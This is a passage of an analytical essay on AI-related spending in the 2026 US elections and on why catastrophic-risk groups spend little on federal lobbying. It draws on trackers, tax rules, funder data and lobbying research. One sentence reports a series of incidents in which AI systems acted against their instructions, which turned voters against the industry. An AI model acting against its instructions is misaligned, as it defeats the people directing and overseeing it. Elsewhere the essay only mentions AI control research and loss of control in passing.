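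Two newer committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, have different backers and a different message. AI-industry employees and teachers' unions back Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns for safety rules and workers' rights, and against what it regards as AI billionaires' attempts to buy elections. Tomorrow Together's leaders include Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. Gage calls these two committees "AI Populists" because they object mainly to who controls AI, and puts Public First in a separate "AI Safety" faction.

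Leading the Future's size seems to have helped its opponents raise money. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, said he began donating after seeing the super PAC's early fundraising (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). He didn't want a repeat of 2024, when in his view crypto money had too much influence on candidates. Other donors told Curi they gave because they feared industry spending would silence politicians.

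### From April to October

By mid-April, the AI industry's committees had spent $8.15 million on the 2026 elections and the safety committees $3.56 million, according to Transformer's tracker. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) still described the safety groups as "far behind" in fundraising. That is hard to reconcile with the $80 million Public First Action had announced two weeks earlier, unless Axios counted only what super PACs had reported. A non-profit's money appears in those reports only when it reaches a committee.

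In August, Arizona Capitol Times (2026) cited White's figures showing that AI-focused committees of all kinds had raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million in federal races. The rest, nearly half, was unspent or had gone to other things.

Public First had probably overtaken Leading the Future in spending on candidates by then. Sledge found that the two networks spent a combined $50.7 million in the primaries. Leading the Future's network had spent $28.4 million by mid-October, including $4.65 million in the previous month. If that $4.65 million was for the general election, the network spent at most about $24 million in the primaries, and Public First spent at least about $27 million.

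In its October filing, Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a planned second gift of $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, and a spokesman for Conway said the investor regretted giving any money. Meanwhile, Guardrails Alliance announced $1.65 million in new donations, Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53.

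Hashim and Irwin say Leading the Future declined because it underestimated OpenAI's employees, alienated donors with partisan moves and misread voters, who turned further against the industry after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted against instructions. Curi reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October. That total includes gifts from individual researchers, so it covers more than super PAC spending.

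### The tally of November 6

| Date | Industry side | Safety and populist side | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | $8.15 million | $3.56 million | Super PAC spending, from Transformer's tracker |
| Mid-October | $28.4 million | $48 million | Leading the Future's network; safety groups and individual donors |
| November 6 | $27.9 million | $44.4 million | Super PAC spending, from Transformer's tracker |

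The last row adds up to $72.3 million. Gage took its figures from Transformer's tracker three days after the election. They include spending for or against candidates but not transfers between committees, which avoids the double counting described above.

The industry's total can't have fallen between October and November, so one of the two figures must be slightly wrong or cover a different set of committees. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that the tracker follows a "curated set" of committees and replaces earlier filings when a committee corrects them. Either practice could account for the difference. The tracker also shows $3.2 million from the industry for one Senate candidate in South Carolina, while press reports give $4.8 million.

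White's tracker puts total AI super PAC spending at $79 million, $6.7 million more than Transformer's. Even if the industry had spent the entire difference, its total would be $34.6 million, still well below $44.4 million.

The November 6 tally predates the committees' post-election reports, which were due on December 3. In the last weeks of a campaign, committees must disclose large payments for or against candidates within 24 hours, and Transformer's tracker already uses those disclosures. The post-election reports therefore add more information about money raised than about money spent.

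The omission of state elections is a bigger gap in these figures. By August, more than $20 million in AI money had gone to state races, mostly from Meta and Google, according to a count by The Tech Oversight Project cited by Arizona Capitol Times. With that money added, the industry's total rises to about $48 million, more than the safety and populist committees spent in federal races. This isn't a fair comparison, because safety donors also spent money in the states, but those committees' $16.5 million lead applies only to federal elections.

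The catastrophic-risk groups spent an estimated $4.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026. The safety and populist committees spent nearly 11 times as much on candidates. The industry's $27.9 million in election spending was about a quarter of what eleven large technology companies spent on lobbying in 2025. On both sides, the election money and the lobbying money came from different sources. Most of Leading the Future's money came from investors and one OpenAI executive, while the largest lobbying budgets belong to Meta, Amazon and Alphabet.

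### The Bores primary

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, which covers part of Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge gives a lower combined total of $21.3 million for the two networks, so Stan's figure for Public First may include allied committees.

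Bores lost to Micah Lasher. The industry had defeated a prominent supporter of regulation, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

Public First got little for its money either. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers had hoped to claim credit for electing an outspoken supporter of AI regulation. According to Fortune, Bores's race was the only one both sides had fought over up to then.

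The primary may still have worked as a threat, since any state legislator who writes an AI bill now knows that it can draw $8 million in attack ads. At least one legislator, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, was not deterred. He refused to give in to White House pressure over his AI transparency bill, made AI super PACs and their money an issue in his campaign, and won a race for the state Senate that month.

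### Results in November

Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The table shows some of the races these super PACs spent money on. Most of the sums come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

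| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's affiliates: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| Montana, 1st district | American Mission: about $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Lost |
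| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI conservative group: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Won |

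Wiener also won his seat, so one of the two best-known sponsors of state laws on catastrophic risk will sit in the next Congress.

Leading the Future had more than $20 million left after the election, so a lack of money does not explain why it was outspent. It has said it will return in 2028. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

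### What a win rate can show

Fairshake reported that its candidates won 86 of the 93 races it spent in, or about 92 percent. White found that they won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of Fairshake's money went to candidates who lost. A committee can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway.

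Leading the Future did some of this in the March primaries. In Texas, American Mission spent $747,550 on Chris Gober, who won outright. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* notes that candidates in Texas primaries face a run-off if no one wins a majority, so an outright win is a sign that the race was never close.

The populist committees' perfect record calls for the same scepticism. Gage reports that all 11 of their targets lost. Tomorrow Together opposed six and Guardrails Alliance opposed five, but both lists include Jon Husted, the Ohio Republican whom Brown beat, so the committees opposed only ten different candidates. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

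The best evidence that party mattered more than AI money comes from Public First, which used the same donors' money to back candidates in both parties. The Democrats it backed won, and the Republicans mostly lost. In Florida's 25th district, Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer, but lost to the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future supported. If voters had been choosing the candidate backed by the safety side, Singer should have done better.

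None of this proves that the money had no effect. Measuring its effect would require knowing how each candidate would have done without it, which can't be learned from a list of winners. Money may also lead candidates to change their positions or decide not to run, and neither would appear in election results.

Observers disagree about how much the issue of AI influenced voters. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that more voters cited other factors, including the cost of living, corruption and the Iran war. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide most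 people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Hashim's view seems the safest, particularly since Hiscott and Hendrycks write for the Center for AI Safety and so would have had reason to claim a larger role for AI than they did.

### How much of the money concerned catastrophic risk

The advertisements contain little about catastrophic risk, and often nothing about AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big paid for one that praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", and American Mission paid for another that called Gober a "MAGA warrior". Both used money from Leading the Future. Public First's committees also ran advertisements in Texas for a Republican and a Democrat that took opposite positions on President Trump and did not mention AI.

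The Tech Oversight Project catalogued more than 175 advertisements by August and found that most did not discuss AI as a campaign issue. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois primaries in March, the AI and crypto committees mostly promised to fight the Trump administration and only occasionally alluded to their own industries.

The super PAC's donors care about AI policy, but to win elections it advertises on whatever issues move voters in a given district. A test based on wording, like the strict count for lobbying, would therefore include very little of the $72.3 million.

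The figure is much higher if judged by the committees' stated aims. Gage describes the Public First network as believing that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that its developers need binding rules now. The populist committees care more about corporate power, jobs and data centres. By mid-October Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates and raised $11.7 million, and Tomorrow Together had announced $4 million in spending. The populist committees therefore probably accounted for between about $5 million and $16 million of the $44.4 million. That leaves $29 million to $39 million from committees whose backers worry about catastrophe, at least seven times what the groups spent on lobbying over 2025 and the first nine months of 2026.

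Even those committees had other aims, such as stopping Leading the Future from frightening candidates. The industry's money is also hard to classify as opposition to safety rules. For example, Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

When AI came up in the campaigns, the issue was often data centres. Annie Andrews, who won the Senate race in South Carolina, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Their objections, such as the effects on the environment and on quality of life nearby, were unrelated to whether a model might escape human control.

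Some candidates raised catastrophic risk without a super PAC's help. In Michigan, the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligent AI and on AI that improves itself, describing the issue as "the existential crisis of our time". El-Sayed won, although Alliance for a Better Future spent just over $1 million on his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers. But Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas and Texas that year, so the result is weak evidence that the proposed ban helped.

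## Why catastrophic-risk groups are outspent on lobbying

The catastrophic-risk groups spent an estimated $2.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, less than a tenth of what Meta spent. Yet donors with similar concerns put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 elections. Possible reasons for the small lobbying budgets include each citizen's tiny stake in safety rules, tax-law limits on lobbying by charities, donors' preference for other kinds of spending, the head start of companies that already employ lobbyists, and the shortage of businesses that would profit from such rules.

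### A firm's savings and a citizen's share

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, is the classic account of why narrow interests organise better than broad ones. A few firms with a lot at stake will each pay to influence policy, but most members of a large public will not, even if their combined stake is far bigger, because each person benefits whether or not they contribute.

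Suppose a firm would save $100 million if Congress dropped a testing requirement, and $5 million of lobbying would raise the chance of that by 10 percentage points. On average, the lobbying saves the firm $10 million, twice what it costs. The firm can justify paying for it even if its competitors save money too.

Now suppose another $5 million would raise the chance of a strong safety law by 10 percentage points, and the law is worth $100 to each of 340 million Americans. The expected benefit is $3.4 billion, 680 times the cost. But each citizen's share is $10, so nobody will pay the $5 million alone. Small gifts have the same problem, because a $10 gift is one 500,000th of the budget and, if influence grows in proportion to money, brings the giver about two-thousandths of a cent in expected benefit.

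Much of the lobbying on AI fits this account. Scale AI spent $1.2 million on lobbying in a year and competes for Pentagon contracts worth hundreds of millions. People who live near a planned data centre also have a concentrated stake and organise readily. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts the world's largest AI safety protest with the crowds a single data-centre dispute can draw in a small town.

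That essay offers the psychological explanation that people find extinction hard to act on. It cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. We would expect full town halls and small protests under either explanation, so we can't tell from turnout which is right.

Olson's argument does less well at explaining why catastrophic-risk groups exist at all. Taken literally, it predicts almost no lobbying for a benefit that everyone shares. The groups exist partly because a few very rich people supply much of the money. Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz provide most of the funds for Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has long paid for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Donors on that scale know that nobody else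 will replace their gifts, so they have little reason to wait for others to pay.

Companies can also fund a public good with their profits from selling a private one. *Olson's Logic of Collective Action at fifty* (Pecorino, 2015) discusses this "byproduct mechanism". Anthropic's $40 million for a group that favours AI regulation may be an example, though Anthropic could also gain from the rules that group wants.

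### What tax law allows charities

Many AI safety organisations are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which lets their donors deduct gifts from taxable income. In return, lobbying cannot be a "substantial part" of what a charity does. The IRS judges this case by case, considering factors such as how much money, staff time and volunteer time the charity spends on lobbying. A charity that lobbies too much in any one year can lose its tax exemption, so a cautious board might well avoid lobbying altogether.

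Most charities can replace this vague standard with the "expenditure test", which sets a dollar limit on their lobbying spending. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* lists the limits.

| Yearly spending on charitable purposes | Lobbying limit |
|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20 percent of that spending |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15 percent of the amount above $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10 percent of the amount above $1 million |
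| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000 plus 5 percent of the amount above $1.5 million |
| Above $17 million | $1 million |

A charity that spends $10 million a year may therefore spend up to $650,000 on lobbying ($225,000 plus 5 percent of $8.5 million). If it spent $750,000, it would owe a 25 percent tax on the extra $100,000, and it could lose its tax exemption if it overspent repeatedly over four years. If its budget grew to $100 million, its limit would rise only to $1 million, or 1 percent of the budget. The law firm Venable's *Lobbying* (2026) confirms that Congress has not raised the $1 million ceiling.

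Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person or family, face stricter rules. They owe a tax on any money they spend on lobbying and cannot choose the expenditure test. They may give general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as they do not earmark the money for lobbying.

Groups that want to lobby heavily therefore often form a separate "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4). The Center for AI Safety, a charity, has its Action Fund for this purpose. These organisations may lobby for their social purpose without limit. Hillier (2026), in *Capitol Hill Climbing*, counts lobbying towards a 49.9 percent cap on their political activities, but the restriction applies to election work.

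Donors to 501(c)(4) groups, however, get no tax deduction. Someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity in 2026 can deduct all but the first $25,000 at a rate of 35 percent, which saves $341,250 in tax and reduces the cost of the gift to $658,750. The same gift to a 501(c)(4) costs the full $1 million. Many foundations, company matching schemes and donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money for later gifts to charity) cannot give to these groups. That excludes about 38 percent of American giving, according to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, an essay by a former employee of the Center for AI Policy.

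All this makes lobbying money harder to raise, but AI safety charities could legally lobby far more than they do. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. If they spend that money evenly, both will spend more than $17 million a year, so each could legally spend $1 million a year on lobbying. Their combined $2 million would nearly match the estimated lobbying spending of all seven catastrophic-risk groups in 2025. Research organisations have good reasons not to lobby, such as keeping a reputation for neutrality, but the tax ceiling does not prevent them from lobbying more.

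### Where AI safety donors put their money

Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical research, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people). Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

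Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 funders. Its funding figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and a projected $1.85 billion or so for 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder passed it to another. Still, the groups spent only $2.3 million on lobbying in 2025, about 0.4 percent of that year's total.

The table combines Manifund's figures with the former employee's review of public grants to 501(c)(4) groups, which dates from 2025.

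| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Public grants to 501(c)(4) groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | One, to Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | None listed |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Several, including the Center for AI Policy and the Action Fund |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now the Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million | Apparently none |

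Funders do not publish every grant, and they may be especially likely to keep political ones private. Allowing for this, the essay estimates that direct advocacy receives less than 3 percent of AI safety funding, with a best guess of about $20 million a year. The author is 90 percent confident that the share is between 1 and 15 percent. The $20 million is almost nine times what the groups reported spending on lobbying. The difference is plausible because advocacy groups also pay for public events, state campaigns and running costs that federal lobbying reports mostly leave out.

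More money goes to training than to lobbying. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, nearly all of them that year, to help people start projects or change careers. The grants totalled $9.15 million, about four times what the catastrophic-risk groups spent on lobbying in 2025. Other donors pay for efforts to persuade the public. The Future of Life Institute, which also lobbies, had one grant programme open in November, for people who make online content about AI safety.

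Donors have reasons to prefer funding research over advocacy. The essay concedes that a failed research project usually wastes only the effort, whereas bad advocacy can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help pass a flawed law that Congress never repeals. A research paper is also easier to judge than a meeting with a senator's aide. The essay adds that major funders employ four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, and that more than ten fellowships train people for AI safety research while none leads directly into advocacy.

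The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 for lack of money, while funders were giving hundreds of millions of dollars to the field. In two years its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides and persuaded three offices to change draft bills. The closure is weaker evidence that donors undervalue lobbying than it appears. A former employee admits that the Center hired too quickly and lost two of its founding team early, and people who knew the funders blamed the closure on those mistakes more than on any dislike of advocacy.

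One reader of the essay suspected that some leading donors might be reluctant to pay for pressure on certain AI companies because they gain if those companies do well. The author doubted this and thought it more likely that some of these donors trust the companies to behave responsibly. Coefficient Giving has since tried to address such worries. In October 2026 it said that by default it would give away its stakes in the AI companies it invests in, so that its policy funding would not depend on how those companies perform.

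A shortage of grantmakers also limits what gets funded. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, dozens of philanthropists want to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but very few advisers can find and vet projects for them. This probably hurts lobbying groups more than laboratories, because judging a lobbyist takes political knowledge that few grantmakers have.

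### Companies with lobbyists already on the payroll

A company that already lobbies on tax, trade and antitrust can add AI to its list at little cost. Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra studied 3,260 publicly traded American firms from 1998 to 2006 in *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (2013). Only 10 percent lobbied at any time in those years. But a firm that lobbied in one year had a 92 percent chance of doing so in the next, and in a typical year 96 percent of the spending came from firms that had lobbied the year before.

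Kerr and colleagues attribute part of this persistence to the cost of starting to lobby. A newcomer has to find lobbyists, teach them its business, learn who its allies are and win the trust of officials. The researchers tested this idea by looking at 2004, when the limit on H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers fell sharply. Firms that used the visas and already lobbied on other subjects began lobbying on immigration, while firms that had never lobbied stayed out, even if they depended heavily on the visas. Among the firms that already lobbied, they found that the response depended on how much the visas mattered to the business, not on how much it had lobbied before.

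AI lobbying since 2023 has followed much the same pattern. More than half of the growth in AI lobbyists came from existing lobbying jobs, and Microsoft paid West Front the same fee whether or not AI was on the list. Many large companies can do this. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) found that 651 of the 836 firms in its sample had filed at least one lobbying report since 2008.

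Experienced teams also bring contacts. Hillier reports that 73 percent of Meta's in-house lobbyists used to work on Capitol Hill. The catastrophic-risk groups have hired only a handful of former congressional staff.

The cost of starting cannot fully explain the gap, though. Anthropic spent $210,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $3.13 million in 2025. More than 100 organisations hired their first AI lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026. The Center for AI Policy ran a team of three for about $75,000 a quarter, so a small non-profit with a willing donor can start lobbying. The head start mainly explains why the companies' totals are so large, since much of that money would have gone to lobbyists even without language models.

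### Who would profit from safety rules

A company that lobbies for a drone contract or a Medicare payment can earn back what it spends, but there is no obvious business in selling lower extinction risk. Climate policy has a business lobby in wind and solar companies, and AI safety would have a similar one if a large industry earned its money by making advanced models safer.

Evaluation firms are the most likely source of commercial lobbying for rules on catastrophic risk. The House drafts of 2026 would require outside audits of the largest developers, which would create customers for these firms. Some critics already see a self-interested lobby forming. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) accuses AI safety experts of using allies in government, industry and the media to install themselves as overseers of AI companies. It singles out METR, a non-profit that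 evaluates advanced models. METR has no shareholders, but a law requiring developers to hire evaluators could still bring it money and influence. However, the accusation is about motives and does not show that evaluators spend much on lobbying.

Security companies could sell protection against the theft of a dangerous model. They would sell the same product to a developer that only wanted to protect its trade secrets, so they can lobby for "cybersecurity" without mentioning catastrophe. Both the strict and the broad counts may therefore omit some lobbying that would reduce catastrophic risk.

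Insurers have a weaker interest in catastrophic risk. A law requiring developers to buy insurance would bring in premiums, and insurers might then demand safety tests before covering a model. But insurance works best for losses that are frequent enough to price and small enough to pay. A catastrophe that killed millions could bankrupt the insurer, and human extinction would leave no one to make a claim. Insurers therefore have more reason to care about smaller, more frequent harms, such as chatbots giving bad medical advice.

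AI developers may profit from safety rules that burden their competitors more than them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that sincere campaigners can make such rules look respectable. But most large developers have resisted the rules, so either the advantage is small or they doubt they would get it.

The lack of sellers follows from Olson's argument, applied to companies instead of citizens. This could change suddenly if a law required audits, because auditors would then have revenue to protect and good reason to lobby against the law's repeal.

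### What the election money rules out

The safety and populist committees spent $44.4 million on the 2026 federal elections, so the wider movement does not lack money. Tax law can't be the main obstacle to lobbying either, because donors funded this election spending under tax rules that are no more favorable. Gifts to super PACs are no more deductible than gifts to lobbying groups, and charities may do some lobbying but may not support candidates at all.

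These donors also gave even though they could have let others pay, many of them to counter the industry's spending. Elections give such donors a visible opponent, a deadline and a result, whereas a lobbying group can offer them little more than a list of meetings, most of them confidential.

Election donors do not always fund lobbying groups, so some of these groups can be short of money even when the wider movement is rich. Gage lists an election committee backed by Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, and another backed by staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* reported in October 2025 that the Action Fund was still "actively looking for funding".

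Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action is a cleaner test because the company barred its use in elections. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), so tax law would let it spend all of that on lobbying, about 17 times what the catastrophic-risk groups spent in 2025. But the money has many other possible uses, including issue advertising and work in the states.

Lobbying also costs little compared with elections, so a movement could fund it generously and still report small sums. The Center for AI Policy spent about $100,000 a year per lobbyist. At that rate, doubling the number of people known to have lobbied for the groups, from 21 to 42, would cost roughly $2 million a year. That is less than half of what Leading the Future's affiliates spent on one Senate candidate in South Carolina.

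Catastrophic-risk groups may find it harder to recruit lobbyists than to pay them. According to the former employee's essay, most AI safety advocates have at least ten years' experience, and newcomers have few ways to enter the field. The essay also cites an estimate by Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center, that an average congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If that is roughly right, extra lobbyists from the same side could soon be competing for the same half-hour. The former employee disagrees, arguing that each meeting tends to make an aide more interested in the next.

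Donors' choices are therefore the best explanation for the groups' small budgets, and the shortage of experienced advocates probably reinforces them. The companies' existing lobbying teams explain much of their higher spending. Olson's argument explains why no industry pays for lobbying on catastrophic risk, but not why a few rich funders, who already pay for so much else, spend so little on it. Those funders could change that quickly. One percent of what Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in 2026 would be about $18.5 million, eight times what the groups spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

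## Whether lobbying money measures the attention of policymakers

Catastrophic-risk groups account for roughly 1 percent of the fees that outside firms earn from AI lobbying, but in September 2026 policymakers were clearly giving catastrophic risk much more than 1 percent of the time they spent on AI. Dozens of members of Congress called for action within days of a public warning that AI could kill everyone, and by mid-October a federal task force had commissioned a study of AI risk.

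Lobbying money may be a poor measure of policymakers' attention. It may not reliably predict who gets the policies they want in Washington, and getting those policies is different from getting attention.

### What research on lobbying has found

The largest study of the first question is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. They drew lobbyists at random from federal disclosure reports, giving more active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked each about the issue they had worked on most recently, which produced 98 issues. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, identified who was on each side, and followed the issues for about four years from 1999.

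Policy did not change on roughly six issues in ten. The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time, while the side with more high-level allies in government won nearly four times in five.

Baumgartner and colleagues give two main reasons why money predicted so little. Rich and poor organisations often work on the same side, so a coalition's total money is a poor guide to who wants what. Existing policy already reflects the past influence of rich groups, so those groups mostly need to defend it.

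At the time of the study, as now, disclosure reports did not break down spending by issue. The researchers had to use organisations' overall resources instead, and an error-prone measure of spending makes any real effect look smaller. Their method also could not have picked an issue that nobody lobbied on, so the study shows much less about how a subject gets onto the agenda than about what happens once a fight has begun.

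Lobbying can be worth paying for even when it has little influence. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Karam Kang (2016) estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment very slightly, but that the policies were worth so much to energy companies that their average return on lobbying spending was above 130 percent. A large lobbying budget may therefore be a better measure of how much a company has at stake than of how much Congress listens to it.

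*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, 2006) offers a different account of lobbying, a theoretical model supported by a review of earlier studies. In the model, a legislator wants progress on several issues but has limited staff time. A lobbyist supplies research, draft text and information about how colleagues will vote, which reduces the staff time needed to make progress on one issue without changing what the legislator wants.

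Suppose a senator splits 100 staff hours equally between AI and farm policy. A lobbyist provides a draft AI bill and a list of likely co-sponsors, which saves the staff 20 hours. The senator can then get further on AI with the same 50 hours, and may spend more than 50 because each hour achieves more. The same help would be useless to a senator who wanted no AI bill. This explains why lobbyists spend so much time with people who already agree with them, which would be odd if their main job were changing minds.

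If Hall and Deardorff are right, lobbying affects attention more directly than it affects votes. This partly supports treating small budgets as a sign of little attention, since legislators who get less help from lobbyists should do less work on the subject. But they may not need much help. If the average congressional aide really has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, a few hours of competent work for a sympathetic office could make a large difference, and $2.3 million a year pays for many hours of work.

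### Bills, hearings and budgets

Counting bills measures attention more directly, though introducing a bill takes a member of Congress very little effort. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, tracked more than 150 AI bills in the Congress of 2023 and 2024. At least four clearly concerned catastrophic risk. Two dealt with AI and biological threats, one would have kept humans in control of nuclear launches, and the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would have created an office to review whether advanced models could help with weapons and cyberattacks.

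Four bills are between 2 and 3 percent of the 150. This is a minimum, because reading all 150 in full would probably reveal more. Even this minimum is higher than the groups' share of lobbying fees.

Hearings are harder to count by topic, because one hearing can cover deepfakes, jobs and biological weapons, the same bundling problem that affects lobbying money. The closed-door "AI Insight Forums" that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer organised in late 2023 are easier to sort, since each had a theme. One of the nine, or 11 percent, was devoted to "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", at a time when the catastrophic-risk groups had barely begun to lobby.

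In July 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley held a hearing at which Dario Amodei and the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified about the dangers of advanced AI. The first lobbying registration by a catastrophic-risk group took effect a week later, so these groups' registered lobbying can't have caused the hearing, although researchers and non-profits had been talking to officials for some time without registering.

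The table shows what became of five later measures.

| Measure | Main provision | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department programme to evaluate advanced AI | Introduced September 2025; sponsors still seeking a vote a year later |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | National Security Agency guidance on protecting AI from theft | Introduced June 2025; not law by January 2026 |
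| AI Kill Switch Act | A shutdown switch that a person can activate | Sponsors still promoting it in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside audits and incident reports for the largest developers | Introduced July 2026; sponsors still promoting it in September |
| Section 1535 of the 2026 defence act | Pentagon committee on advanced AI | Law |

The AI Risk Evaluation Act is the closest of these to the catastrophic-risk groups' concerns, because it covers loss of control and superintelligence. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it, and the US Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) shows that it went to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day. Developers who broke its rules would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

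Neither sponsor sits on that committee. Legisletter found only one co-sponsor among the committee's 28 members, evidently Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who signed on in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), Blackburn might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but the AI industry's opposition could still stop it.

The security bill would require much less. Darin LaHood introduced the House version, which went to the Intelligence Committee, according to congress.wiki (2025). That version would have the National Security Agency identify weak points in AI data centres and at leading developers, and consider when the government might need to build highly secure AI systems of its own. FedScoop reported that Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version. As of January 2026, AGORA's *Advanced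 AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) still listed the bill as not enacted. Members of Congress who have no interest in loss of control can still support a bill about theft by foreign powers, so support for it is only partly evidence of concern about catastrophe.

Congress did pass Section 1535, as part of the annual defence act. The section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 1, 2026, with the deputy secretary of defence and senior officers of every service as members. The committee's work includes planning for systems more capable than today's, up to artificial general intelligence. But the committee sets no rules for AI developers, and Section 1535 is one of many cybersecurity and AI provisions described in the Congressional Research Service's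 *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

Spending is a stricter test of attention, because Congress has to take the money from something else. In its 2024 spending law, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the new AI Safety Institute, a fiftieth of the value of the Pentagon contract that Scale AI won in 2026. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, so a search for "safety" would now miss it.

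Lobbyists from both camps supported the institute. In October 2024 Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council organised a joint letter asking Congress to give the institute a permanent legal basis. More than 60 organisations signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Congress finished its session without doing so, despite the number of signers and the size of their budgets.

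### The warnings of September 2026

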